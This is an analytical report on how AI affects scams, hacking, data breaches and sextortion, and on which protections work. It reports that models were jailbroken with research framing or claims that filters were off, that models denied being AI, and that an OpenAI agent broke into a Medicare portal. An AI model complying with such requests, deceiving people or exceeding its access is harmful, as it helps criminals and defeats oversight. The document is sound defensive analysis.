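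Criminals most commonly use a hijacked home device by adding it to a botnet, a network of infected devices under one controller, which brings in little money per household. They use the device to flood websites with traffic or rent out its internet connection. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million television boxes. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that the manufacturer had put the malware on the boxes itself and sold access to criminals. Customers of such services pay to make their traffic appear to come from an ordinary home, which helps them commit advertising fraud and break into accounts. The owner of the box may notice nothing, and most of the harm falls on the people whose accounts the criminals attack.

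AI-discovered flaws played no part in that scheme, since the buyers brought the malware home. A flaw did help the Kimwolf botnet, which infected millions of television boxes almost overnight. Its operators got into other people's local networks through a weakness in services that rent out home internet connections. Once they controlled one device in a home, they could attack others that the router normally shields from the internet.

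Carlini and colleagues argue that AI will let criminals attack many targets and exploit each one thoroughly. They suggest that language models could make hijacked home devices more profitable. Today criminals use these devices only as internet connections, because writing separate code for each model of camera or baby monitor takes too long. They describe how a language model could explore an unfamiliar device, find out whether it has a camera or microphone, and look for something worth money. They didn't test this, but they did have a model imitate the login pages of devices on a home network, which could help an attacker who already controls the router steal the owner's passwords.

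In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. One extension describes images, and an attacker could hide code in a picture that would run when a user asked for a description. Another extension fetched settings from a website whose address had expired. Anyone who registered the address could have changed what the extension's users saw, including on their bank's site, without contacting any of them.

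The search cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw. The researchers concluded that it wouldn't pay yet, based on the average reward of $501 that companies with millions of users pay for reports of similar flaws. If a flaw affecting a million users is worth $501, one affecting 1,000 users is worth about 50 cents in proportion, so $90 is 180 times too much. A hundredfold fall in price, like the one from the original GPT-4 to a later small model, would remove most of that gap. But the reward is a poor guide to what a criminal could earn, and the $90 leaves out the time people spent checking false reports. Current models are much stronger and can do more of the checking themselves.

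The researchers wrote to the developers of the flawed extensions, but only one replied and fixed the problem. If AI finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can send out a fix the next month, but an abandoned extension has no one to fix it. The only remedy is for users to delete it, and few will hear that they should.

### Break-ins at organizations

Companies and public bodies run servers that anyone on the internet can reach, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for somebody to click. These organizations can also afford a ransom and hold data on many people. Attackers quickly exploit new flaws in internet-facing software. In early 2026 an AI research agent discovered a flaw in a product by BeyondTrust, which makes remote-access software. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven days.

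In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep records on over 200 million patients. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck set up decoy servers running the software and saw the first attacks within a day. Over 23 days it recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. The attackers stole the decoys' database passwords and left themselves a way back in. The decoys held no real records, so no patient was affected, but a small clinic that installs updates once a quarter would have been open to the same attacks for weeks. VulnCheck had published many of the flaws the day before, so the speed of the attacks also shows how publication can help attackers.

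The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

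Japan's figures rose even more sharply. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The number of reports doesn't show how many people had data exposed, and one break-in at a supplier can produce reports from many of its clients.

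AI can help a criminal working alone attack many organizations. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. A demand that large has to go to the organization, and the patients or residents in the files are only a means of pressuring it. Criminals can also use stolen files to blackmail the people in them, but the economics of that are different.

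Data can also leak without a criminal being involved. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, but anyone whose data had been at risk would have had no warning for three months.

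### What happens to the people in the data

People whose data is exposed in a breach do not necessarily lose money because of it. *Personal Information* (US Government Accountability Office, 2007) examined the 24 largest breaches that the media had reported between 2000 and mid-2005. It found evidence of fraud on existing accounts after three breaches and of criminals opening new accounts after one. It found no clear evidence of identity theft for 18, and there was too little information to judge the other two.

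That study is old, and a lack of evidence of harm is only weak evidence that no harm occurred. Criminals may keep stolen data for a year or more before using it, and a victim whose details have leaked from several companies can't tell which leak the thief used. Google's comparison of stolen passwords, described earlier, gives a more direct measure. It linked a company breach to a tenfold higher risk of a hijacked account, far below the risk after a fake login page.

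The Bureau of Justice Statistics survey for 2021, in which 9% of residents were victims of identity theft and lost $880 on average before refunds, allows a rough upper limit. Suppose that the average resident's data leaked once that year and that every identity theft resulted from a leak. Then about 9% of exposures would have led to a theft, at an average cost of

0.09 × $880 ≈ $79

per exposure. The true figure should be much lower. Many people's data leak more than once a year, thieves also get card numbers in other ways, and banks refund much of what they take.

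More breaches add little to this kind of theft because criminals already have far more logins than they can use. The larger danger is that criminals will use AI to exploit stolen details that used to be too tedious to sort through. A scam caller is more convincing if they know the date of someone's last hospital appointment, and a language model can find that date among a million stolen records and put it into a script. Medical histories and dates of birth also stay useful to criminals for years because, unlike passwords, they can't be changed after a leak. No study has yet measured how much such details raise the success rate of scam calls.

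### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a connection to a bank private and proves that a software update comes from its maker. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

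Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

To read a victim's encrypted traffic, a criminal who learned the methods would still need access to the network between the victim and the bank, for example by controlling a café's Wi-Fi, and could reach only a few people at a time that way. Intelligence agencies would gain more because they have better access to networks and more patience. A weakness in digital signatures would be worse for the public, because a criminal who could forge a software maker's signature could pass off malware as an automatic update. Passkeys and cryptocurrency wallets also depend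 on signatures. The companies haven't said whether the findings affect any of these.

The only useful thing an ordinary individual can do is install updates, because banks, browser makers and phone makers control the switch to new algorithms. Bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement, so everyone who held it lost value on paper even though nothing was stolen.

### When ordinary criminals get the same tools

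The strongest models belong to a few companies, which can refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and nobody can withdraw it after its release. The research group Epoch AI estimated on October 16, 2026, that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

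Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws with Claude, in April 2026. Downloadable models of similar ability would follow six or seven months later, in October or November. The British agency dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, slightly earlier, but criminals with resold access to a closed model don't have to wait for a downloadable one. With the same delay, models as capable as those that made the cryptographic discovery would be downloadable in June or July 2027 at the earliest, just after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have switched. The wait could be longer because the models that made the discovery are unreleased. Finding the weaknesses may also take more computing power than most criminals can afford.

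A half-year delay before downloadable models catch up protects only people whose software is fixed in that time. Phones and browsers usually get fixes within days. A clinic may take months to update its software, and its patients have no say in when that happens. A router that its maker no longer supports will still have the same flaws when the delay ends.

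## Extortion with private data and fabricated images

A criminal who has stolen someone's files can demand money from that person instead of from the organization that held the files. Somebody used to have to read through the files to find a secret worth using for blackmail, but language models can now do the reading. Sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images, no longer requires a real picture because image generators can make one of someone who never posed for it.

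### Searching a mailbox for secrets

Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models can read through private data, using the Enron archive of half a million old emails from 150 employees of the energy company. They first searched it for passwords. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, and just over 30% of its results were wrong. Cheap language models found more than 600, with under 5% of results wrong. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the models cost $60 to $100, which pays off once a password is worth more than about 40 cents. The gap widened when the researchers translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each language, while the language model's count hardly changed.

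Criminals already have more passwords than they can use, so better tools for finding them change little, but secrets are harder to find. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's email and asked it to describe everyone that employee wrote to. It correctly identified one man's wife and the coworker with whom he was having an affair. In another test, models went through 540 photos from one researcher's phone and extracted relatives' birth dates, home addresses and medical information from a scanned invoice.

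Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that reliably found the affair, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. The table assumes a cost of $3,000, or $20 per mailbox, and that one in four people with such a secret would pay.

| Price of the model | Reading one mailbox | Finding one affair | Getting one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $20 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
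| Ten times cheaper | $2 | $300 | $1,200 |
| A hundred times cheaper | $0.20 | $30 | $120 |

The average loss per extortion complaint to the FBI was about $1,370 in 2025. At that average, this kind of blackmail would have lost money at early-2025 prices, but it would roughly break even if prices fell tenfold and make a good profit if they fell a hundredfold. Prices had already fallen a hundredfold from GPT-4 to a small model, so a tenfold fall since early 2025 is likely and a larger one is possible. But the rate of one affair in 150 mailboxes rests on a single case, and a modern mailbox may hold far more text than an Enron employee's did.

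Blackmail could also make people with modest savings worth attacking. A thief who empties bank accounts needs victims with money, but a blackmailer can look for an affair, a diagnosis or a hidden debt in anyone's messages.

No case of criminals using AI to find secrets and blackmail ordinary people in bulk has become public. In the closest known case, a criminal used Claude Code against 17 organizations and sent the demands to the organizations rather than to individuals. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because blackmail victims have good reason to stay quiet and couldn't tell whether a person or a program had found their secret.

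### Bluffs and conversations

In the most common extortion message, the sender falsely claims to have hacked the recipient's webcam and recorded them, and demands cryptocurrency. The sender may quote an old password from a company breach as proof. Few people pay, but sending a million emails costs little more than sending a thousand. AI adds little to this scam beyond varied wording that gets past spam filters.

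Interactive extortion takes more work. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, describes the usual pattern. An offender uses a fake social media account to persuade a teenage boy to send an intimate picture, then immediately demands money. The offender has to converse with each victim before and after the demand, and language models reduce this kind of labor in romance scams.

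In late 2023, NCMEC noticed that blackmail of children had become much faster, according to Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025). Previously, an offender might spend days or even years on one child. The change may be due more to motive than to AI, because criminals who want money have less reason to prolong contact than those who want more images.

Canada's tipline for child exploitation, Cybertip.ca, warned in October 2026 that offenders increasingly use AI to make a sexual image of a teenager, often from just a profile photo, instead of persuading them to send one. Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, reports that many victims paid. Another Cybertip.ca alert describes offenders superimposing a young person's face on a photo or video to make them look nude, then demanding money or gift cards. AI makes these images and videos more convincing and removes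 the need for skill.

Extortion with a fabricated picture costs much less per target than a fake emergency call in a cloned voice. The call requires research on two relatives, whereas a single social media profile supplies the victim's face, a way to contact them and often a list of friends to whom the sender can threaten to send the picture. The picture also lets the sender carry out a threat that would otherwise be a bluff. By the break-even used earlier for phishing, if delivering a message costs one cent and adding a picture costs another three, the picture is worth adding when it makes more than four times as many people pay. Nobody has measured that ratio, but plain bluffs succeed so rarely that a fourfold increase seems plausible.

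Britain's National Crime Agency and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed, issued guidance to parents after seeing more offenders exploit ordinary photos that are openly available (*New guidance for parents and carers*, 2026). In May, experts urged schools to take pupils' photos off their websites, according to the IWF's list of press coverage.

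### What the counts show

| What is counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sextortion reports to the FBI, all ages | more than 75,000 | no figure |
| Financial sextortion of children, reports to NCMEC | more than 50,000 | no figure |
| Confirmed reports of sextortion to Britain's Report Remove helpline for under-18s | 394 | above the 2025 total |
| Report Remove reports with images the child believed were faked | 397 | 420 |

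The FBI figure comes from CyberScoop, which also reports that the bureau referred more than 5,700 of the reports, under 8%, to NCMEC. Adults evidently make up much of the FBI's count, which may also include many bluff emails. NCMEC's count covers children, and most of its reports come from technology companies. Among reports from the public where the reporter's relationship to the child was known, 94% came from the child or a parent (NCMEC, 2026).

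NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024, and the total rose by more than a third in 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake-Up Call* (2025) gives 13,842 reports for the first half of 2024 and 23,593 for the first half of 2025, which leaves about 22,000 for the second half of 2024 and about 26,000 for the second half of 2025. Most of the increase therefore came in late 2024, soon after a new American law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. Some of the growth is probably due to better reporting, but offenders are also moving victims more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing.

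Boys account for 98% of the British sextortion cases in IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), and most were aged 14 to 17. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* puts their share at 95% in 2026.

Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated sexual images of children in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. If fabrication had already become the normal method of blackmail for money, one would expect many more boys in these images. This suggests that most of this blackmail used pictures the victims had sent, although extortionists may never post their fakes where the IWF looks.

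Reports of faked images to Report Remove came in twice as fast in 2026, but not all of them involve extortion. NCMEC is also tracking cases where classmates make the pictures with "nudify" apps. In IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), "faked" covers anything the child believed was altered, with or without AI, and the helpline has only recorded whether children believed this since 2025.

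The FBI's AI label is more useful for extortion than for phishing, because victims know if they never posed for a picture. In 2025, 2% of extortion complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million. This suggests that fabricated images were still uncommon in the cases Americans reported, although a victim might call a picture "fake" without mentioning AI.

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. About 182,000 of the rest involved people who possessed AI-made images or tried to make them, and NCMEC doesn't say how many of them were blackmailing anyone.

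### Harm that losses don't record

Extortion was the second most common complaint to the FBI in 2025, with 9% of the total, but accounted for only 0.6% of the money lost. Teenagers have little money to take, and under-20s reported losing $67.1 million to online crime of all types, less than 1% of what people over 60 lost.

NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after financial sextortion. Counselors at Childline, the British helpline that runs Report Remove with the IWF, describe children who are frightened, ashamed and unable to tell an adult. Police can investigate only some of the cases. In Tennessee, four agents were trying to identify and find more than 150 child victims, according to the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI, 2026).

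One way to include this harm in a ranking is to give it a price. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. NCMEC doesn't say how many years its count covers, but if the deaths were spread over four years, they would add about

9 × $13 million ≈ $117 million

a year, nearly as much as the $122.5 million that extortion victims of all ages reported losing in 2025. This leaves out everyone who survived, and any deaths that nobody connected with blackmail.

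Survivors' distress has no agreed dollar value, but the value that would change the ranking can be estimated. Romance and other confidence fraud cost $929 million in 2025, about $807 million more than extortion. Divided among NCMEC's 50,000 reports, the difference is about $16,000 each. Anyone who values the harm of a typical case above that, excluding the payment, should rank extortion higher. The estimate is rough because NCMEC's reports come from around the world, many extorted children never appear in them, and romance fraud also leaves people ashamed and alone. A ranking could instead list severe personal harm in a separate column, which avoids putting a dollar value on it but leaves readers to weigh the two columns themselves.

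### Removing pictures and refusing to pay

Image-matching services use a hash, a short code that software computes from a picture. NCMEC's free service Take It Down computes hashes of intimate images taken before a person turned 18 and sends them to participating platforms, which can block matching uploads. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos. Report Remove can also block a picture before anyone has posted it. StopNCII, a similar service, covers adults.

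Blocking images in advance matters because removal is slow. Companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove images after NCMEC notified them, and a blackmailer needs only minutes to send a picture to a victim's classmates. Hashing works less well against fabricated images because the victim may never have had a copy to submit, and an offender can make a new picture with a different hash. Matching also doesn't work on platforms that don't take part or in encrypted messages that the company can't check. Britain's online regulator is requiring more sites, including pornography services, to match images, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

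In 2024 Instagram began giving teenagers more restrictive accounts by default, with private profiles and limits on messages from strangers. Private profiles should help because extortionists use visible friends and relatives to make their threats believable, but there is little public evidence on how much the change has reduced extortion. The profile picture also stays visible, which can be enough to make a fake image. The IWF wants phones to block nude images for teenagers, which could stop them from sending real pictures but wouldn't affect fake ones.

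Laws now cover many fabricated images as well as real ones. In Canada, a sexual image of a minor is illegal even if it was made by altering an innocent photo with AI, according to Cybertip.ca. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults or to possess AI models designed for making abuse images of children. These offenses were due to take effect on June 29, 2026, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In the United States, the 2025 Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including fabricated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws are more likely to deter a classmate or an app developer than an extortionist abroad, who was already committing a crime, but the removal deadline helps victims regardless of who made the image.

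The usual official advice is to stop replying, keep screenshots and the offender's username, and tell someone who can help. NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying rarely ends the blackmail. NCMEC gives no figures, but its claim fits the blackmailer's incentives. A victim who pays once shows that another demand is worth making, while publishing the picture earns the blackmailer nothing and removes their leverage. Some offenders do publish, and software that sends threats at almost no cost could make offenders more persistent with people who refuse to pay.

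In the United States, NCMEC answers calls at 1-800-THE-LOST, and anyone in crisis can call or text 988. Victims should be wary of anyone who charges for the same help. Cybertip.ca's *Think twice before accepting help with removing images online for a fee* warns of self-described hackers and reputation firms that approach people who have already been blackmailed.

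## Protections that work against several scams at once

Romance scams, faked endorsements and calls impersonating a bank depend on the same few services. Scammers may use an AI model to write or talk, but they need an advertising account or a phone network to reach people, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to move the money. A safeguard in one of those services can work against many scams at once. Better AI weakens safeguards that have to recognize a fake message or voice, but it has less effect on those that control something scammers can't generate, such as a bank account.

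### AI developers' safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse to help with crime, but the results are very uneven. In 2025 Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests for phishing messages aimed at older people to each of six leading models. Some requests were blunt, some posed as university research, and some claimed that the safety filters were off. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of request. Each model received only ten requests of each type, so a result of 70% could reflect a true rate from about 40% to 90%.

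Even a high refusal rate doesn't stop a persistent criminal. If a model refuses nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, getting an answer takes ten attempts on average. Criminals can also hide their purpose, because an email offering free coffee is ordinary marketing unless its link is harmful. In the trial with older volunteers, Meta AI wrote the free-coffee email even though the prompt stated the goal was to scam people.

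Filters that check a model's output do no better with romance scams. Gressel and colleagues ran scam dialogues through Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, and the three flagged 0.0% of them. These filters look for content such as hate speech, threats and sexual material, and a scammer asking how someone's day went uses none of these. A detector built for scams might do better, because a developer can see more than a single chat, including the instructions that give the model a false identity and other conversations running from the same account. The researchers also found that systems from every major vendor would pose as a human and deny being an AI.

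Developers also ban accounts, and OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks. A ban interrupts a group's work, and the investigation behind it can reveal how the group operates. But a banned group can open another account, buy resold access or download an open-weight model, which it can retrain to stop refusing requests. Using a downloadable model that is months behind the best is a disadvantage for criminals looking for software flaws. It matters very little for scam chat, since a model from early 2025 could already keep a stranger's trust for a week. Heiding and Lermen propose requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse and letting victims sue companies with inadequate safeguards. These measures could bring careless companies up to the level of careful ones, but they wouldn't affect models that criminals run themselves.

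### Advertisements and calls

Scammers still have to reach people. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), 58% of the authorized payment scams that British banks recorded in the first half of 2026 began online, and 16% began over phone networks. Each route accounted for a third of the money lost, which works out to an average of about £1,300 per online case and £4,700 per phone case. The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which wants technology and phone companies to share the cost of fraud.

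Advertiser verification checks who is paying for an advertisement. It can block even a perfect deepfake if the company behind the ad can't prove that it is licensed to sell investments. Google has applied such a rule to financial advertisements in Britain since September 2021. Losses to all authorized scams fell by 17% the next year, from £583.2 million to £485.2 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The rule's contribution is unclear because pandemic restrictions were ending at the same time, the number of cases rose by 6%, and many of these scams had nothing to do with Google. Losses to investment scams reached a record £221.5 million in 2025. Scammers can get around verification by hijacking an approved advertiser's account, and AI helps them forge identities. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, writes in the UK Finance report that criminals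 already use synthetic identities and faked selfies to pass ID checks.

Screening advertisements requires recognizing fakes. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform in a trial, the platform's detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30%. The benefit depends on the starting rate, which UK Finance doesn't give. A platform that went from catching 50% to catching 65% would let through 30% fewer scam advertisements, but one that went from 10% to 13% would let through about 3% fewer.

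American phone companies have had to verify caller IDs since mid-2021, using a system in which the company that originates a call vouches for the number. Complaints to the FTC about automated calls fell from about 3.4 million in 2021 to 1.1 million in 2024, but reported losses to scams that began with a phone call rose from $692 million to $948 million. The verification probably did more against recorded messages than against callers who hold a conversation. An AI agent can also hold a conversation, and it can call from a properly registered number.

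### The Singaporean and Australian schemes

Singapore keeps a register of names, such as those of banks, that may appear as the sender of a text message. Since January 2023, phones have labeled texts from unregistered names "Likely-SCAM". The government reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, after a voluntary version of the register began. That comparison overstates the register's effect, because a wave of texts impersonating one bank raised the starting figure in December 2021, and banks then stopped putting clickable links in their messages. The register checks the sender's name, not how well the message is written, so AI doesn't weaken it. But it can't stop a criminal who texts from ordinary phone numbers, as the users of Magic Cat did, or who moves to a messaging app. Singapore's total scam losses rose from about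 S$660 million in 2022 to S$1.1 billion in 2024.

Since December 2024, Singapore has also required banks and phone companies to cover phishing losses that result from neglecting certain duties, such as sending transaction alerts. The rule doesn't apply to victims who knowingly sent the money, but a law that took effect in July 2025 lets police order banks to block transfers by someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed. Losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, before police had this power.

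Australia opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to pool reports from banks, phone companies and online platforms, and to get scam websites taken down. The fall in Australian losses described earlier continued until 2024, when losses were A$2.0 billion. They rose slightly in 2025. The center's effect on losses is hard to separate from the effect of the banks' own measures. In mid-2023, for example, Commonwealth Bank began holding some first-time payments to cryptocurrency exchanges for 24 hours and capping such transfers at A$10,000 a month. A law passed in 2025 allows fines of around A$50 million for banks, phone companies and platforms that neglect scam prevention, but it came after losses had fallen.

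### Training and warnings

Many employers train their staff to recognize phishing. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested such training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The study randomly assigned people to watch training videos, to watch the videos and then do interactive exercises, or to get no training until the experiment ended. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months. Training made no significant difference to how many people clicked (p = 0.45) or reported the email (p = 0.42), and the measured effects were negligible.

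The difficulty of the email mattered much more than the training. About 7% of people clicked on easy emails, which had many visible flaws and little to do with their work, and 15% clicked on hard ones. Language models can write messages with fewer flaws and more relevance to the recipient's work, and the training didn't help enough to offset this.

The untrained group was small because the company needed most staff to complete their annual course. Its members had probably taken the course in earlier years, so the experiment measured the value of repeating it. But the result agrees with a study of more than 19,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, which found no benefit over a longer period.

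Other studies are more favorable to training. In laboratory experiments, people got better at spotting phishing in the short term if they practiced and got immediate feedback. Ho and colleagues (2025) studied about 19,500 hospital employees and found a difference of less than two percentage points between trained and untrained staff. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The strongest result in favor of warnings is still Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment with AI callers, in which participants were warned about exactly the kind of call they were about to get. This suggests timing matters more than general education.

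Reports from a few alert people can also protect the rest. In Rozema and Davis's study, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. Once an email is reported, a company can delete it from every inbox. Individuals have no security department, but their email and phone companies can use reports from customers in the same way.

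### AI that warns of scams

Software that monitors phone calls can warn people while a scam is under way. In late 2024 Google began testing a Pixel phone feature that uses a small on-device model to alert the owner if a conversation resembles a scam, for instance when a supposed bank employee asks for an urgent transfer. Google gave no error rate when it launched the feature.

Such a tool, like cloned-voice detectors, needs a very low false alarm rate. Suppose it catches 90% of scam calls and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 2 calls in 1,000 are scams, it gives more than five false warnings for each correct one. If it listens only to callers who aren't in the phone's contacts, and 1 in 20 of those is a scammer, nearly five warnings in six are correct. But this version would miss a scammer who clones the voice of the user's daughter and appears to call from her number.

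Published accuracy figures for scam detectors come from written messages. They range from 97% for phishing emails, in the test described earlier, to zero for romance scams. Heiding and Lermen point out that a scam message can be identical to an honest one, and that criminals can use the same models to rewrite a message until it passes. They also cite a case where hidden text in an email caused Gmail to display a false security warning. Scams may be easier to detect on a call than in an email, because the caller eventually has to ask for money or a code.

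### Name checks and payment delays

Before a transfer, most British banks compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. The largest banks introduced this check in 2020, and nearly all the others had it by late 2024. It works well against a criminal who poses as a home buyer's lawyer and supplies new account details, because the name won't match. Using AI to write a more convincing email from the lawyer doesn't change the name held by the receiving bank.

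UK Finance distinguishes between scams in which the payment goes to someone other than the intended recipient and scams in which it reaches the intended recipient, who is a fraudster.

| Type of scam | Share of losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Share of losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected (false invoices, impersonated bosses, banks or police) | over half | £139 million | 24% |
| Dishonest recipient (purchases, investments, romance, advance fees) | under half | £437 million | 76% |

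Losses to redirected payments fell by at least a third in five years, while losses to dishonest recipients more than doubled. Name checks are a likely cause of the fall, although the banks also improved their warnings and fraud monitoring. Name checks do little against dishonest recipients, because someone who trusts an investment adviser expects to see the adviser's company name. UK Finance concedes that these customers also tend to ignore warnings.

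Delays give the victim time to reconsider or talk to somebody. Since October 30, 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Branch staff are also trained to call the police when a customer seems to be a victim. They made 12,034 emergency calls under this scheme in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. Romance scams offer several chances to intervene, since the average victim makes 9.7 payments before realizing what has happened (UK Finance, 2026). But once a customer has convinced the bank that the first payment is genuine, later ones look normal. Scammers already coach victims on what to tell the bank, and an AI model could do that during the bank's call.

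### Compulsory refunds in Britain

Since October 7, 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into sending money. The sending bank normally has five business days to refund the customer, and the receiving bank covers half. The rule covers transfers within Britain, up to £85,000 per claim. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were seriously careless, unless a vulnerability made them easier to deceive. In June 2026, the Reuters journalist Seers reported that Britain was still the only country with such a rule.

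Two measures of its effect point in opposite directions.

| What is counted | Before | After | Date used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam payments by domestic transfer, reported within six months | average for April to December 2023 | 21% lower, or £73 million a year | when the victim paid |
| All authorized scams, full year | £484.0 million (2024) | £576.4 million (2025) | when the bank closed the claim |
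| All authorized scams, half year | about £259 million (first half of 2025) | £316 million (first half of 2026) | when the bank closed the claim |

The 21% fall comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned to judge its own rule. The increases come from UK Finance, whose members pay the refunds. Both can be right because victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule began. Because of this delay, Frontier Economics couldn't assess investment scams, the most costly type.

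That explanation will soon stop applying. With an 18-month delay, claims closed in the first half of 2026 would be for payments made around October 2024, when the rule began. If the rule also prevents investment scams, the losses UK Finance reports for them should start to fall by 2027. Small purchase scams, which people notice quickly, make up 69% of cases, and the total number of cases rose by 25% in a year. Frontier Economics saw the same trend starting in the spring of 2025.

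The evidence that the rule caused the 21% fall is moderately good. The rule gave receiving banks their first financial reason to shut down money mules' accounts. The five banks that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut its share of their incoming payments by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of that difference would be expected without the rule, since a bank with an unusually bad record in one period tends to improve in the next. Name checks were also extended to smaller banks, and 72-hour holds introduced, at about the same time.

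Refunds have helped victims more than the fall in scams has. The share of losses returned rose from 54% to 65%. In 2023, victims bore 46p of every £1 lost. After the rule, losses were 79p for every £1 lost in 2023, and victims bore about 28p of that. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher refund rate of 88% because it leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover.

### Protections that don't need to spot the fake

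One argument for concentrating on payments is that banks don't have to tell whether a voice or a video is genuine. This is most true of refunds, because a victim gets the same refund however good the fake was, and a more convincing fake makes it harder for the bank to call the victim careless. It is nearly as true of controls on receiving accounts, because an account that takes in money from strangers and forwards it within minutes looks suspicious even if a language model wrote every message to the victims. Banks still have to spot some fakes, since criminals can use AI to open more accounts with forged identities, but they check each account holder instead of every message.

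It is much less true of warnings and questions, which have to persuade a customer who already believes the scammer. British fraud figures show criminals increasingly tricking customers into making payments themselves as banks get better at blocking thieves. These authorized scams made up 35% of payment fraud losses in 2020, 45% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Losses from payments the customer never approved fell by 10% between 2020 and 2025.

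Bank protections also work only when the money passes through a bank. Frontier Economics found that losses from individuals' international payments, which the refund rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, also excluded, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, an estimate scaled up from 13 firms. Cryptocurrency scams were growing before the rule, so the rule can't have caused all of that increase. In the United States, more than half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, so a copy of the British rule would miss a large share of them.

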